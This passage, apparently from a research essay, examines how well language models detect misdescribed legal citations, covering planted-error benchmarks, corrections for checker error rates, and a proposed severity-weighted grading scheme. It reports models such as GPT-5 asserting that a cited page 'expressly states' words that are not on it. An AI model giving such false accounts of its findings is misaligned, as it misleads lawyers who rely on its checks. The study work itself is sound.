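One of the rare misses at the easy level happened because the randomly chosen replacement was on a related subject. A brief quoted *Wesberry v. Sanders* on the power of courts to review how states draw congressional districts. The program swapped in *Bartlett v. Strickland*, a Voting Rights Act case that also deals with redistricting. The model accepted the citation, although the quoted sentence isn't in *Bartlett*.

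GPT-4o had the highest recall on wrong pages in opinions and Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest, but GPT-4o also rejected more than a third of the valid citations. It flagged wrong pages less than twice as often as valid citations, while Opus flagged wrong pages nearly nine times as often. A lawyer with time to check only a few flags would be better off with Opus.

Every model was better at detecting wrong pages in briefs than in opinions, by 12 to 26 points. Verma suggests that briefs may make narrower claims, which would make a wrong page stand out more, but didn't test this.

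### Support that isn't on the page

Verma read the explanations GPT-5 generated when it accepted a wrong page. About two-thirds of them included a claim that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that isn't there.

One paragraph cited *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* for the point that courts shouldn't make agencies justify their decisions "in any particular manner". The supporting passage is on page 462, but Verma changed the page number in the citation to 457. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the text "includes this exact language". It may have memorized the sentence in training, since *Chenery* is a famous case, or taken the words from the paragraph it was checking. A lawyer who read the explanation would reasonably think that GPT-5 had found the words on the cited page.

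In another example, the altered page of *United States v. Seckinger* came from a dissent about government contracts. GPT-5 said the passage emphasized the rule that courts read unclear contracts against whoever wrote them. The dissent doesn't state that rule.

An ordinary text search would have caught many of these misses. Most of the hard examples quote the cited opinion word for word, and in 92% of the ones that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words weren't on the altered page. In the other 8%, they apparently were, so GPT-5 may have been right to accept those examples.

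Verma then wrote a stricter prompt, telling the models to check that any quoted words appear in the text, to judge the page and not the whole case, and to avoid claiming that a page "expressly states" something they couldn't find there. The prompt also included an example of a wrong page on the right topic.

With this prompt, recall on wrong pages rose by 10 to 28 points in opinions and by 7 to 36 points in briefs. The false positive rate also rose, by 1 to 25 points, with the largest increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In opinions, that model caught 78% of wrong pages, up from 59%, but it also rejected 36% of valid citations, up from 12%.

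Verma concludes that the prompt made models more skeptical overall without making them more selective. This fits Gemini 2.5 Flash but not Claude Opus 4.6, whose recall in opinions rose from 36.5% to 51.5% while its false positive rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%. Claude raised more flags, and they were slightly more reliable. GPT-5's recall improved by 10.5 points even for paragraphs without a quotation, so the prompt did more than make it search for matching words.

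### Is a wrong page a misdescription?

The study's main result comes from the hard level, but a wrong page number is only a borderline misdescription. In one example, a court cites *Technical Resource Services v. Dornier* for the duty of courts to reconcile a jury's answers where they can. Verma changed the page number from 1464, where the support appears, to 1467, but the altered citation still describes the opinion correctly.

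A model that accepts this citation is wrong about the page but right about the case. The original prompt didn't clearly specify which mattered. It instructed models to consider whether "the cited document" addressed the issue, even when they were shown only one page. The large gains from the stricter prompt suggest that some models had been judging the whole case. This ambiguity doesn't excuse false claims about what the page contains, but it makes 37% to 61% a poor estimate of the share of false accounts of a holding that a model would catch.

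The medium-level errors are closer to the kind that worries judges. Each cites a real case on a related subject for a rule the case doesn't contain, much like the citation of *Blackwell v. Eskin*, and models caught 74% to 93% of them. But Verma never changed the claim itself, so none of the planted errors exaggerates a holding, drops an exception or reverses the result. Verma doesn't present them as copies of the mistakes language models make when drafting.

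Verma had tried a more realistic method, having a language model subtly rewrite the paragraph but leave the citation unchanged. The model often changed text that belonged to a different citation, so Verma abandoned the method.

Some of the assumed labels may also be wrong. Three legal analysts each labeled 23 citations from each collection, and they agreed with the assumed labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Individual agreement ranged from 70% to 96%. If 12% of the labels were wrong, and the mistakes were spread evenly, a perfect checker would appear to have a recall of 88% and a false positive rate of 12%, close to the 13.1% false positive rate of GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

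The labeling mistakes can't be spread evenly, because models could hardly catch nearly all the unrelated cases if 12% of those labels were wrong. The mistakes could be concentrated among the citations to wrong pages. The analysts saw the whole cited opinion, while the models saw only a page, so an analyst who found the support on page 1464 might well have called the citation good. But with only 23 citations per collection, the disagreements amount to about three or four per analyst, too few to tell whether this is what happened.

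### The LePhantomCite benchmark

Liu and colleagues at Princeton built LePhantomCite, a broader test with 1,300 short texts. Of these, 1,000 are excerpts from briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021. The team chose those years so that few, if any, of the original errors would come from chatbots. The other 300 are statements of holdings that language models wrote from memory, and only 42 of them were correct.

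The team planted errors of its five types in half of the excerpts. A program invented each fake case by making up a series of law reports and adding random numbers. It created mismatches by swapping the name or reference for that of another real case, and wrong pages by picking an earlier page of the same opinion. A language model created misquotations by replacing one or two words with synonyms, such as "resides within those exclusions" for "falls within those carve-outs", and misrepresentations by rewriting the holding. A senior expert on the team reviewed 40 of the misrepresentations and agreed with 95% of the labels.

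Unlike Verma's models, the models in this test had to find the opinions themselves. They worked as agents, taking up to 30 steps such as looking up a citation in the free database CourtListener, searching the web or searching within an opinion. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors this way, compared with 58.2% without tools.

That second figure is surprisingly high for a model that couldn't look anything up. GPT-5 may have remembered some of the cases, but some planted errors can also be recognized from the text alone. An expert could tell without searching that "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183" is invented, because there is no fourth series of the *California Reporter*. Invented cases in real filings usually look more plausible.

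The team published the results in May 2026 and revised them in June. GPT-5's recall differed greatly by type of error, and its recall for wrong pages also differed greatly between the May and June versions of the results.

| Error | Number in the benchmark | GPT-5's recall, May | GPT-5's recall, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case doesn't exist | 158 | 100% | Over 80% |
| Name and reference don't match | 189 | 97.1% | Over 80% |
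| Wrong page | 177 | 18.2% | 52.8% |
| Misquotation | 167 | 82.6% | 95.2% |
| Misrepresentation | 416 | 84.0% | 83.2% |

Liu and colleagues blamed the low figure for wrong pages in their May results on missing page numbers in free databases rather than on the model. The June figure is nearly three times as high with the same model, so GPT-5 probably had better access to page numbers or made better use of them. In the revised paper, 19.9% of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. That is an obstacle, but it seems too small to explain why GPT-5 still missed nearly half of the wrong pages.

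Liu and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation is the hardest error to detect, but their own figures show that wrong pages are harder. GPT-5's 83.2% recall for misrepresentation also needs careful interpretation, because 258 of the 416 errors in that group are the false holdings from the set of 300. These are natural errors made by models, but each text in the set is little more than one claim followed by one citation, and 86% of the claims are false. A checker that recognized the format and flagged every claim would have 100% recall on that part of the test. However, the other models in the May version caught only 50% to 56% of all misrepresentations, so GPT-5 was clearly doing something better.

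GPT-5's precision, the share of its flags that were right, was 40.8%. Some false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener. The test included 132 correct citations that a lookup there couldn't find. GPT-5 flagged a quarter of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two-thirds. In one of the team's examples, a brief cited a ruling by its Westlaw number, 1996 WL 451054, and CourtListener returned nothing. GPT-5 then searched the web, found a document on a University of Michigan website with the same number and the name of the case, and correctly accepted that the ruling existed.

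Other errors came from poor use of the 30 steps. Liu and colleagues studied the invented cases, mismatched names and misquotations that GPT-5 had missed, and found that it had run out of steps in 36.7% of them. It often repeated a failed search instead of concluding that the case didn't exist. GPT-5 would struggle more with real briefs. The longest one the team collected has more than 1,000 citations, while a typical excerpt in the test has two.

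The newest model in the two legal studies is Claude Opus 4.8, which Liu and colleagues tested in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running agents. It had a recall of 62.8% and a precision of 76.1%, so it missed more errors than GPT-5 but raised far fewer false alarms. The tests of these two models used different software and prompts, so the differences in results may not come from the models alone. Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested eight models on VeriCite, but its citations are scientific, so the results may not carry over to law. Current models would probably do better on both legal tests.

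### Errors that lawyers made themselves

Liu and colleagues checked GPT-5's false alarms and found 17 mistakes in the original briefs. Seven were misspelled names, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*. Three were wrong volume numbers, two were wrong pages and five were small misquotations. The team corrected the answer key and made another group of doubtful cases optional, so models got credit for flagging them with no penalty for missing them.

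One of the 17 may not be a lawyer's mistake. The brief from *Gametek v. Zynga* has the words "so theoretical and broad" where the Supreme Court wrote "so abstract and sweeping", and the team planted its misquotations by replacing words with synonyms. The same brief also cites page 67 instead of 68, and the team's program for planting wrong page numbers always moved them earlier. Perhaps some planted errors ended up in what the team took to be the original text.

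None of the 17 is a false account of a holding, but the team reviewed only false alarms about invented cases, mismatched names and misquotations. The lawyers may still have misdescribed some cases, and a model that found a real misrepresentation in one of the briefs would normally have lost points for it.

Verma's test has the same weakness, since it treats every original citation as valid. If 5% of those citations were bad, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning caught them at the same rate as the planted wrong pages, about 3 of the 13.1 percentage points in its false positive rate would be correct detections.

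### From flags to a rate

Even a fairly low false positive rate can greatly inflate a measured error rate when errors are rare. On wrong pages in opinions, GPT-5.4 with reasoning had a recall of 59.8% and a false positive rate of 13.1%. Given 1,000 citations, of which 50 are bad, a checker with those rates would flag about 30 of the bad citations and about 124 of the 950 good ones. Only about one in five of those 154 flags would be correct, and a researcher who simply counted them would report an error rate of about 15% when the true rate is 5%.

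Other models would give very different results for the same collection:

| Checker | Bad citations caught | Good citations flagged | Reported rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18 | 39 | 5.7% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, stricter prompt | 26 | 48 | 7.4% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 30 | 124 | 15.4% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 332 | 36.2% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stricter prompt | 39 | 346 | 38.5% | 10% |

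The measured rate in the first row is close to the true rate only by luck. Opus misses 32 bad citations and wrongly flags 39 good ones, so the errors nearly cancel out in the total. Most of the citations it flags are actually good.

LePhantomCite's precision figures have a similar problem, because about a quarter of its citations contain errors. If each flag counts as one citation, GPT-5's results imply a false positive rate of roughly 40%, and Claude Opus 4.8's imply roughly 6%. In a collection where only 5% of citations contained errors, GPT-5's precision would fall from 41% to about 10%, and Opus's from 76% to about 34%. These estimates are rough because a model can flag several parts of one citation.

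A checker can also understate the rate. With GPT-5.4 with reasoning as the checker, missed errors would outnumber false alarms once the true rate passed about 25%, and a true rate of 40% would be measured as about 32%. Because the checker overstates low rates and understates high ones, it makes good and bad systems look more alike than they are. If one chatbot misdescribes 5% of its sources and another 10%, their measured rates would be 15.4% and 17.8%.

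### Correcting the rate

If the checker's error rates are known, some algebra can recover the true rate. Let *m* be the true share of bad citations, *q* the share that the checker flags, *r* its recall and *a* its false positive rate. The checker flags a share *r* of the bad citations and a share *a* of the good ones, so:

*q* = *rm* + *a*(1 − *m*)

Solving for *m* gives:

*m* = (*q* − *a*) / (*r* − *a*)

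In the example, *q* is 15.4%, so *m* is (15.4 − 13.1) / (59.8 − 13.1), or about 5%.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical tests, where it uses the share of people who test positive to estimate the share who have the disease. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models' answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the same form as above.

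The correction doesn't need the labeled data to contain the same share of errors as the data being measured. This makes it well suited to benchmarks with planted errors, which usually contain far more errors than real documents do. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues kept the true share of correct answers at 50% in the data they wanted to measure, and varied it from 25% to 75% in the labeled data used to estimate the judge's error rates. Several other methods became biased, but this one did not. It does need the judge's error rate on good items to be the same in both sets, and likewise for bad items.

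The corrected rate can also be very imprecise. Suppose people label 100 good and 100 bad citations and find exactly the error rates in the example. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives the corrected rate of 5% a margin of error of about 14 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 19%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the false positive rate. Most of the citations are good, so a small error in estimating how often the checker flags good citations has a large effect on the corrected rate.

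The same people could have read 200 citations chosen at random from the collection and counted the bad ones, with a margin of error of about 3 points. To reduce that to 1 point, they would have to read about 1,800 citations directly. With the checker, they would need about 21,000 labeled citations, even if running it on the rest were free.

A checker with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would reverse this, and the correction would need only about a third as many labels as direct reading. Lee and colleagues found both outcomes in practice. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, none of seven model judges gave more precise results than human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, a different benchmark.

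### When the correction fails

The formula can give a negative rate, which is impossible. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that this happens whenever the checker flags a smaller share of citations than its false positive rate. It could easily happen if someone borrowed error rates from another study. For example, GLM-5.1 flagged 15.9% of Jeong's biomedical citations and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 10.6%. Correcting those figures with the legal error rates used above gives 6% and −5%. Neither result is meaningful, because error rates vary by judge and by task.

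When a checker barely separates good citations from bad ones, *r* is close to *a* and the formula divides by a number near zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this makes the result unstable. GPT-4o-mini caught 59.5% of the wrong pages in opinions, almost the same share as GPT-5.4 with reasoning, but it also flagged 43.7% of valid citations. An error of one point in its flagged rate therefore shifts the corrected rate by more than six points, compared with about two for GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

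The correction can't help if the checker flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out transactions for customers, describes a judge that was known to miss most defects and reported none in one deployment. With no flags and no false alarms, the formula gives a true rate of zero whatever the recall is. The study also cautions against combining figures that count different things. Its recall of about 20% counted types of defect, while its flagged rate counted turns in a conversation.

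Verma's figures may have a milder version of that mismatch. The 59.8% recall covers only citations with a page number, for which the model saw one page. The 13.1% false positive rate apparently covers all valid citations, including those for which the model saw the whole opinion. If the model rejects valid pages more often than valid opinions, 13.1% is too low for a collection in which every citation has a page number. If the real false positive rate were three points higher, at 16.1%, and the true error rate were 5%, a correction using 13.1% would put the error rate at about 11%.

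Researchers often have to assume that a judge's error rates carry over to new material. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a language model judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point, and the researchers corrected its results for 65,704 pairs. They had measured its errors on a set built around AI-written reviews but also applied the correction to pairs of human comments, an assumption they call plausible but untested.

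For misdescribed sources, the most doubtful assumption is that a checker catches natural errors as often as planted ones. Call its recall on natural errors *r*ₙ and its recall on planted errors *r*ₚ. If its false positive rate is the same in both settings, then:

corrected rate = true rate × (*r*ₙ − *a*) / (*r*ₚ − *a*)

Suppose the true rate is 20% and *r*ₚ is 59.8%. The corrected rate will be 11.5% if the checker catches 40% of natural errors, and 28.7% if it catches 80%. Adding more planted errors of the same kind won't fix this bias, because it only makes the estimate of *r*ₚ more precise.

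Verma's three levels show how much the choice of planted error can matter. If GPT-5.4 with reasoning flagged 30% of a collection, the corrected rate would depend on which errors the researcher had planted to measure its recall:

| Planted error | Recall | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated case | 99.8% | 19.5% |
| Another case from the same document | 90.3% | 21.9% |
| Wrong page | 59.8% | 36.2% |

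Natural errors are a mix of easy and hard ones to catch, and no one knows the proportions. Some, like the *Rimstat* citation in *Mata*, involve a case on a different subject and should be easy to catch. A holding that a lawyer has stretched slightly could be harder to catch than any error Verma planted. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to real filings and encourage others to add natural errors.

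Measuring recall on natural errors would require people to read a random sample of citations in full, without the checker's help, and then see which of the bad ones it flags. At a true rate of 5%, they would have to read about 2,000 citations to find 100 bad ones. They would then know the error rate in that collection to within about one percentage point, so the measured recall would be useful only for other collections with similar errors.

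## How could a misdescription be graded?

Even in a perfectly corrected error rate, a slightly overstated holding counts the same as a reversed one. To tell them apart, someone has to grade each citation on several points and decide how much each kind of failure matters. The scheme proposed here is untested as a whole, although most of its parts come from published work on legal AI, citators and machine translation.

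### Six things to record

The closest published proposal is *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026). It proposes that graders record separately whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, whether it applies in the right place and on the right date, and whether it has the authority the answer gives it. Support alone has seven labels, including one for a source that backs only part of the claim and one for unsettled questions of law.

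In their example, someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the time limit for an appeal is 30 days. A chatbot says yes and cites the federal rule that sets a 30-day limit. The rule is real and on the right topic, but the next provision gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A person who asked on day 40 might abandon an appeal that was still possible.

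*LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test of legal AI agents, also separates invented sources from misdescribed ones. Citing Article 1062 of China's Civil Code for a rule on married couples' joint debts counts as misdescription, because that article is about joint property. A third category covers citations with the right article but the wrong paragraph.

The proposal has six entries for each citation:

| What the grader records | Possible entries | Origin |
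|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Yes, no | Published |
| Are the page and any quotation right? | Right or wrong, for each | Published |
| How does the claim relate to the source? | Supported, overstated, reversed, silent or partial | Published, with one added test |
| Whose view does the citation report? | The court's holding, a dictum, a dissent, a party's argument | Published |
| Is the source still good law? | Yes, in part, no | Published |
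| Does the argument survive correction? | Yes, in a weaker form, no | New |

The landlord's citation of *Harrow v. Pell* shows why a citation needs more than one grade. The case exists and is still good law, and the page number and quotation are correct. But the quoted words come from a dissent, the court held the opposite, and correcting the error leaves the landlord with no argument. Magesh and colleagues found a similar problem in legal research tools, which sometimes confused a party's arguments with the court's own statements.

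To fill in the last entry, the grader replaces the description with an accurate one and checks whether the argument still works. In the briefs for Glenn Whiting, the false quotation from *Continental Vending* would pass because the decision does support the point, but the claim about *Alvarez* would fail. Taranukhin and Shwartz apply a related test by grading only "consequential" claims, whose truth or falsity would plausibly change what the user does. This needs its own entry because a mere omission can matter, as in the 30-day answer, which leaves out an exception that covers the person who asked.

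Separate entries are worth the trouble only if a failure on one doesn't simply predict a failure on another. Seo and colleagues found some evidence that it doesn't when they graded web citations on fidelity to the source, the suitability of the source, and the fit between the source's purpose and the question. If the failures were independent, 0.42% of citations would fail on all three, and 0.42% did. A single combined grade would therefore have mixed largely unrelated problems.

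The six entries leave out whether a decision binds the court that reads the brief. Taranukhin and Shwartz record this, and Verma lists it among the things lawyers weigh that a yes/no test ignores. A Tennessee ruling may carry little weight in California, but a lawyer misdescribes it only by presenting it as binding there, not by citing it openly as a Tennessee ruling. The grader would have to note that error under the entry for whose view the citation reports.

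### Entailment in both directions

Most entailment metrics check only whether the source entails the claim. Also checking whether the claim entails the source helps identify the kind of failure. No claim could entail a whole opinion, so the grader first writes a short statement of what the court held, *H*, and compares it with the claim, *C*. For *Harrow*, *H* might be "A landlord who changes the locks without notice owes the tenant damages, even after the lease has ended."

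| Test | Grade | Example of *C* |
|---|---|---|
| *H* entails *C* | Supported | A landlord who changes the locks without notice after the lease has ended owes the tenant damages. |
| *C* entails *H*, but *H* doesn't entail *C* | Overstated | A landlord who changes the locks, with or without notice, owes the tenant damages, even after the lease has ended. |
| *H* entails that *C* is false | Reversed | A landlord who changes the locks without notice after the lease has ended owes the tenant nothing. |
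| None of these | Silent or partial | A landlord who changes the locks without notice must let the tenant back in. |

A coherent claim can't be both overstated and reversed. If the claim *C* entailed the holding *H*, and *H* entailed that *C* was false, then *C* would entail its own falsehood. The grades other than "overstated" correspond to the usual three labels in natural language inference. "Overstated" requires an additional test of whether the claim entails the holding. Unlike in VeriCite, a claim narrower than the holding counts as supported.

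The tests can misclassify a sentence that makes more than one claim. Suppose a brief says that a landlord in this position owes damages and the tenant's legal fees. That sentence entails *H*, so the tests grade it as overstated, although the real problem is that it adds legal fees, which the court never discussed. If the grader splits the sentence first, the part about damages is graded as supported and the part about fees as not addressed in *Harrow*.

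Exceptions are harder to grade. If a statute says that landlords needn't give notice when a tenant has abandoned the apartment, and a brief says that they must always give notice, the statute contradicts the brief. Under strict logic, the brief's claim therefore counts as reversed, although it is right about most landlords. Demir and Canbaz (2026) follow this logic in *When Citations Mislead?*, where changing "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of" in a test of legal claims produces a refuted claim. For grading severity, it would be better to reserve "reversed" for claims that get the main rule or the outcome backwards, and to treat a dropped exception as an overstatement. The entry on whether the argument survives would still show when the exception mattered.

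Graders also have to agree on how much legal knowledge to use. One decision in the same test says only that a defendant violated section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law. A claim accurately describes the crime as leaving the scene of a personal injury accident, but Demir and Canbaz label it "not found" because the decision doesn't use those words. Taranukhin and Shwartz's label for support that depends on a definition or cross-reference would probably apply here, and most lawyers would surely accept the claim.

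The test has 3,396 claims, which a language model wrote from 85 decisions of New York's highest court. The seven models that Demir and Canbaz tested read the full decisions, and the best labeled 97% of the claims correctly. On average, though, the models accepted 15.4% of the claims that weren't in the decision, compared with 4.3% of those the decision refuted. An automatic grader is therefore more likely to miss a claim that isn't in the source than one the source refutes. Among the refuted claims, the hardest were those that credited the majority's holding to a dissent or a dissent's view to the majority. The models got 86% of these right on average, and two models got only 77%.

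### Two uses for citators

When a claim is about how one case treated another, a citator supplies a reference answer. Suppose a second invented case, *Moss v. Crane*, refuses to apply *Harrow* because the tenant was running a shop, but a brief says that *Moss* followed *Harrow*. The grader looks up *Harrow* in a citator and finds *Moss* under "distinguished by", which shows that the brief may be wrong before the grader reads either opinion. The grader still has to read *Moss*, because citators mislabel many treatments.

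The order of the labels also gives a rough measure of how wrong the brief is. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz rated treatments from 1 (a neutral citation) to 5 (a case that is no longer valid), with "limited or distinguished" at 3, and scored each answer by its distance from the correct level. Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 0.39 levels on average. About 79% of its answers were exactly right, so its wrong answers must have been off by nearly two levels on average.

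Their scale has no level for "followed", so it would need one before anyone could grade the brief about *Moss*. The scale also treats calling an overruled case neutral and calling a neutral case overruled as equal errors of four levels. The first mistake is usually worse for a lawyer, who may build an argument on a rule that no longer exists.

Citators can also serve as a model for writing labels. Shepard's editors need express language to record a treatment, and a grader could similarly enter "reversed" only after copying out the sentence that contradicts the claim. Demir and Canbaz asked their models for a word-for-word excerpt with each label. For "silent", the grader would have no sentence to copy, so they would record which parts of the opinion they had read.

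Shepard's labels also have definitions and an order. Kirschenfeld's comparison slightly favored them over KeyCite's looser phrases, though the sample was too small to be conclusive. Adding more levels doesn't necessarily make a scale more precise. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) describes a nine-level scale for the severity of language models' errors, but only six of the levels were reliably distinct in a pilot study with human ratings.

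### Weighting errors by severity

Researchers in machine translation have long given different weights to different errors. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), professional translators marked the errors in news translations by people and machines. Each minor error added 1 penalty point, each major error 5, and each passage too garbled to analyze 25. One of the two human translations from Chinese into English had the worst score for minor errors of all ten versions, but it came second overall because it had so few major ones.

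Counting all errors can give a very different impression from counting only major ones. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) describes a study in which a human interpreter made 49 errors and an AI system made 28. Most of the interpreter's errors were omissions, and the rates of major errors were much closer, at 1.9 per 1,000 words for the interpreter and 1.4 for the AI system.

To see what weights would do to legal citations, suppose two invented chatbots each write 100 citations and get ten wrong:

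| Error | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 8 | 0 |
| Mild overstatement | 2 | 4 |
| Reversed holding | 0 | 4 |
| Overruled case, accurately described | 0 | 2 |

A count of fabrications gives A eight errors and B none, so B looks far better. A yes/no support metric also puts B ahead, but only by 92 supported citations to 90, because an overruled case still counts as support if its text matches the chatbot's claim. If the metric covers only real sources, A does better, failing on 2 of 92 citations (about 2%) while B fails on 8 of 100.

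For a weighted score, let *f* be the penalty for an invented case, *o* for an overstatement, *r* for a reversal and *v* for an overruled case. A citation that fails in several ways gets only its largest penalty, so a false quotation from an invented case doesn't count twice. The totals are:

A = 8*f* + 2*o*

B = 4*o* + 4*r* + 2*v*

| Weights | *o* | *f* | *r* | *v* | A | B | Worse system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
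| All errors equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| All serious errors equal | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 42 | 34 | A |
| Inventions count most | 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 82 | 34 | A |
| Reversals count most | 1 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 54 | B |
| Inventions count little | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 34 | B |

The ranking does flip. If reversals and overruled cases have the same penalty, B is worse when *f* is less than (3*r* + *o*) / 4. With *r* at 5 and *o* at 1, the two systems tie when the penalty for an invention is 4 points.

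The right weights depend partly on who uses the score. A court whose software looks up every citation will easily catch A's eight invented ones, so it should care more about the remaining errors. A disciplinary panel might weight invented citations heavily because they are strong evidence that a lawyer read nothing.

### Are the weights arbitrary?

Critics could fairly object that anyone can choose weights to make a favored system win. Simpler scores also have weights, but they are harder to see. Counting only invented citations gives every other error a weight of zero, and a yes/no metric gives a reversed holding the same weight as a mild exaggeration.

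Some rankings also hold for a wide range of weights. Anyone who thinks an invention is at least as bad as any other error can't rank A ahead of B, whatever weights they choose. If we pair A's two overstatements with two of B's, and each of A's eight inventions with one of B's eight remaining errors, A's error is at least as bad in every pair. People who think reversals are worse than inventions have to choose specific weights, and a table like the one above shows at which weights the ranking changes.

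Published weights offer limited guidance. Freitag and colleagues tried penalties from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings with clear differences between systems. Those criteria are statistical and don't measure how much harm a major error does. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) compared four sets of weights for minor, major and critical errors. The best set, 1, 5 and 10, still did poorly, scoring 0.27 on a correlation measure of ranking stability where a perfectly stable ranking would score 1. The other sets scored about 0.05.

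A very high top weight can also make the most serious errors outweigh all the others. *LQM* (2026), another scheme for grading translations, gives critical errors 25 points. With that penalty for reversals and overruled cases, B would score 154, with 150 of those points coming from six citations. The result would then depend almost entirely on where graders drew the line between major and critical errors. Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical level because they expected that line to be highly subjective. *LQM* also doesn't allow scores below zero, so all translations bad enough to reach zero get the same score. Counting penalty points per 100 citations, with no upper limit, would avoid this.

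Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest using a written guide to harm to set the weights before anyone sees the results. Errors about deadlines, custody, detention or immigration status would count as high risk, and errors in background remarks as low risk. They also want researchers to report how the results change under other weights. Their guide weights errors by the subject of the claim, while the scheme here weights them mainly by kind. A full score would probably need both. Publishing the raw counts for each kind of error would let readers apply their own weights.

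### Checking agreement between graders

Severity grades are useful only if different graders give similar ones. Ordinary kappa isn't ideal for checking this, because it treats every disagreement alike. A grader who calls an error minor when a colleague calls it serious loses as much as one who misses the error completely. Weighted kappa gives credit for near misses:

weighted κ = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

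Here *D*ₒ is the average distance between the two graders' levels, and *D*ₑ is the average distance that chance would produce, given how often each grader uses each level.

Suppose two lawyers each grade the same 100 citations as accurate (0), a minor error (1) or a serious error (2). Each gives 60 zeros, 20 ones and 20 twos, and they agree on 90 citations. By chance they would agree on 44, and their grades would differ by 0.8 levels on average. Ordinary kappa is 0.82, whether the ten disagreements are by one level or two.

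| The ten disagreements | *D*ₒ | Ordinary kappa | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All between accurate and minor | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| All between accurate and serious | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Both pairs of lawyers agree equally often, but the second pair's disagreements are more worrying, and only weighted kappa shows this difference. Some researchers square the distances, which penalizes large disagreements even more. Anyone who reports a weighted kappa should therefore say which version they used.

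Weighted kappa works only for entries that have an order, such as severity. An entry that distinguishes a dissent from a party's argument has no natural order, so it needs ordinary kappa. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend a separate agreement figure for each field, since graders will probably agree more about whether a case exists than about what it supports. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) uses a simpler method for translations, giving half credit when two people mark the same text as an error but disagree about its severity.

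### Disputes over what a case holds

Some disagreements between graders reflect real uncertainty in the law. In *The Bramble Bush* (1930), the American law professor Karl Llewellyn explained that lawyers have two accepted ways to read a precedent. They read an unhelpful case narrowly, confining it to its facts, and a helpful one broadly, as authority for a general rule.

Judges have the same freedom. Spriggs and Hansford argue that Supreme Court justices broaden or narrow precedents to suit their policy preferences. In their statistical model, the Court had a 10.9% chance of following a relevant precedent whose politics matched the majority's, and a 2.9% chance when the precedent was at the greatest political distance from the majority. The figures measure whether the Court followed a case, not how broadly it read the case. Still, they make it hard to believe that every opinion has one neutral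 reading that graders could find. *Caveat Lector* (2024) warns that there may be no undisputed "legal ground truth", especially for questions that require interpretation.

A grader can allow for this by writing two versions of the holding:

- Narrow: A landlord who changes the locks without notice owes the tenant damages.
- Broad: A landlord who forces a tenant out without notice, by any means, owes the tenant damages.

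If the narrow version entails a claim, the claim is supported on any fair reading. If only the broad version entails it, the claim is arguable. This would apply to a tenant who cites *Harrow* against a landlord who drove people out by cutting off the heating without notice. If neither version entails the claim, the grader goes on to the other tests. To prevent the claims from influencing the two versions, two lawyers could each write one before seeing any claims. Later decisions can also settle the matter. If appeals courts have already applied *Harrow* to heating, the claim about heating is more than arguable.

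An arguable claim would carry no penalty if the brief presents it as an argument, and would count as a mild overstatement if the brief presents it as settled law. This follows Taranukhin and Shwartz, who accept a good-faith argument for extending the law if it describes current law accurately, makes clear that it seeks an extension, and discloses opposing authority. Similarly, the lowest of five severity levels in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) includes errors that some translators wouldn't consider mistakes.

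Many serious errors, such as citing an invented case or presenting a dissent as the court's decision, don't depend on interpretation.

### The cost of expert grading

Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a first test with 250 questions and 1,500 to 3,000 pairs of claims and sources would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time, which is 2.5 to 10 minutes per pair. The estimate is probably too low for case law, because the topics they suggest, such as appeal deadlines and eligibility for benefits, often depend on short written rules, and a long opinion takes much longer to read. They also warn that difficult items may take longer than they estimate.

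Even at ten minutes per citation, two lawyers who each graded the same 400 citations would need about 133 hours in total. If 4% of the citations reversed a holding, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. A sample of this size is enough to show that a system has a problem, but not to distinguish it reliably from a system with a rate of 3%.

Much of the work doesn't need a lawyer. A program can look up the case and search for quoted words, and a model can suggest how the claim relates to the source. Lawyers could then read everything the model flags, plus a random sample of what it accepts. The sample is needed to correct the results for errors the model missed. Most citations need only some of the six entries, since an accurate one has nothing to correct.

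### Ways to game the score

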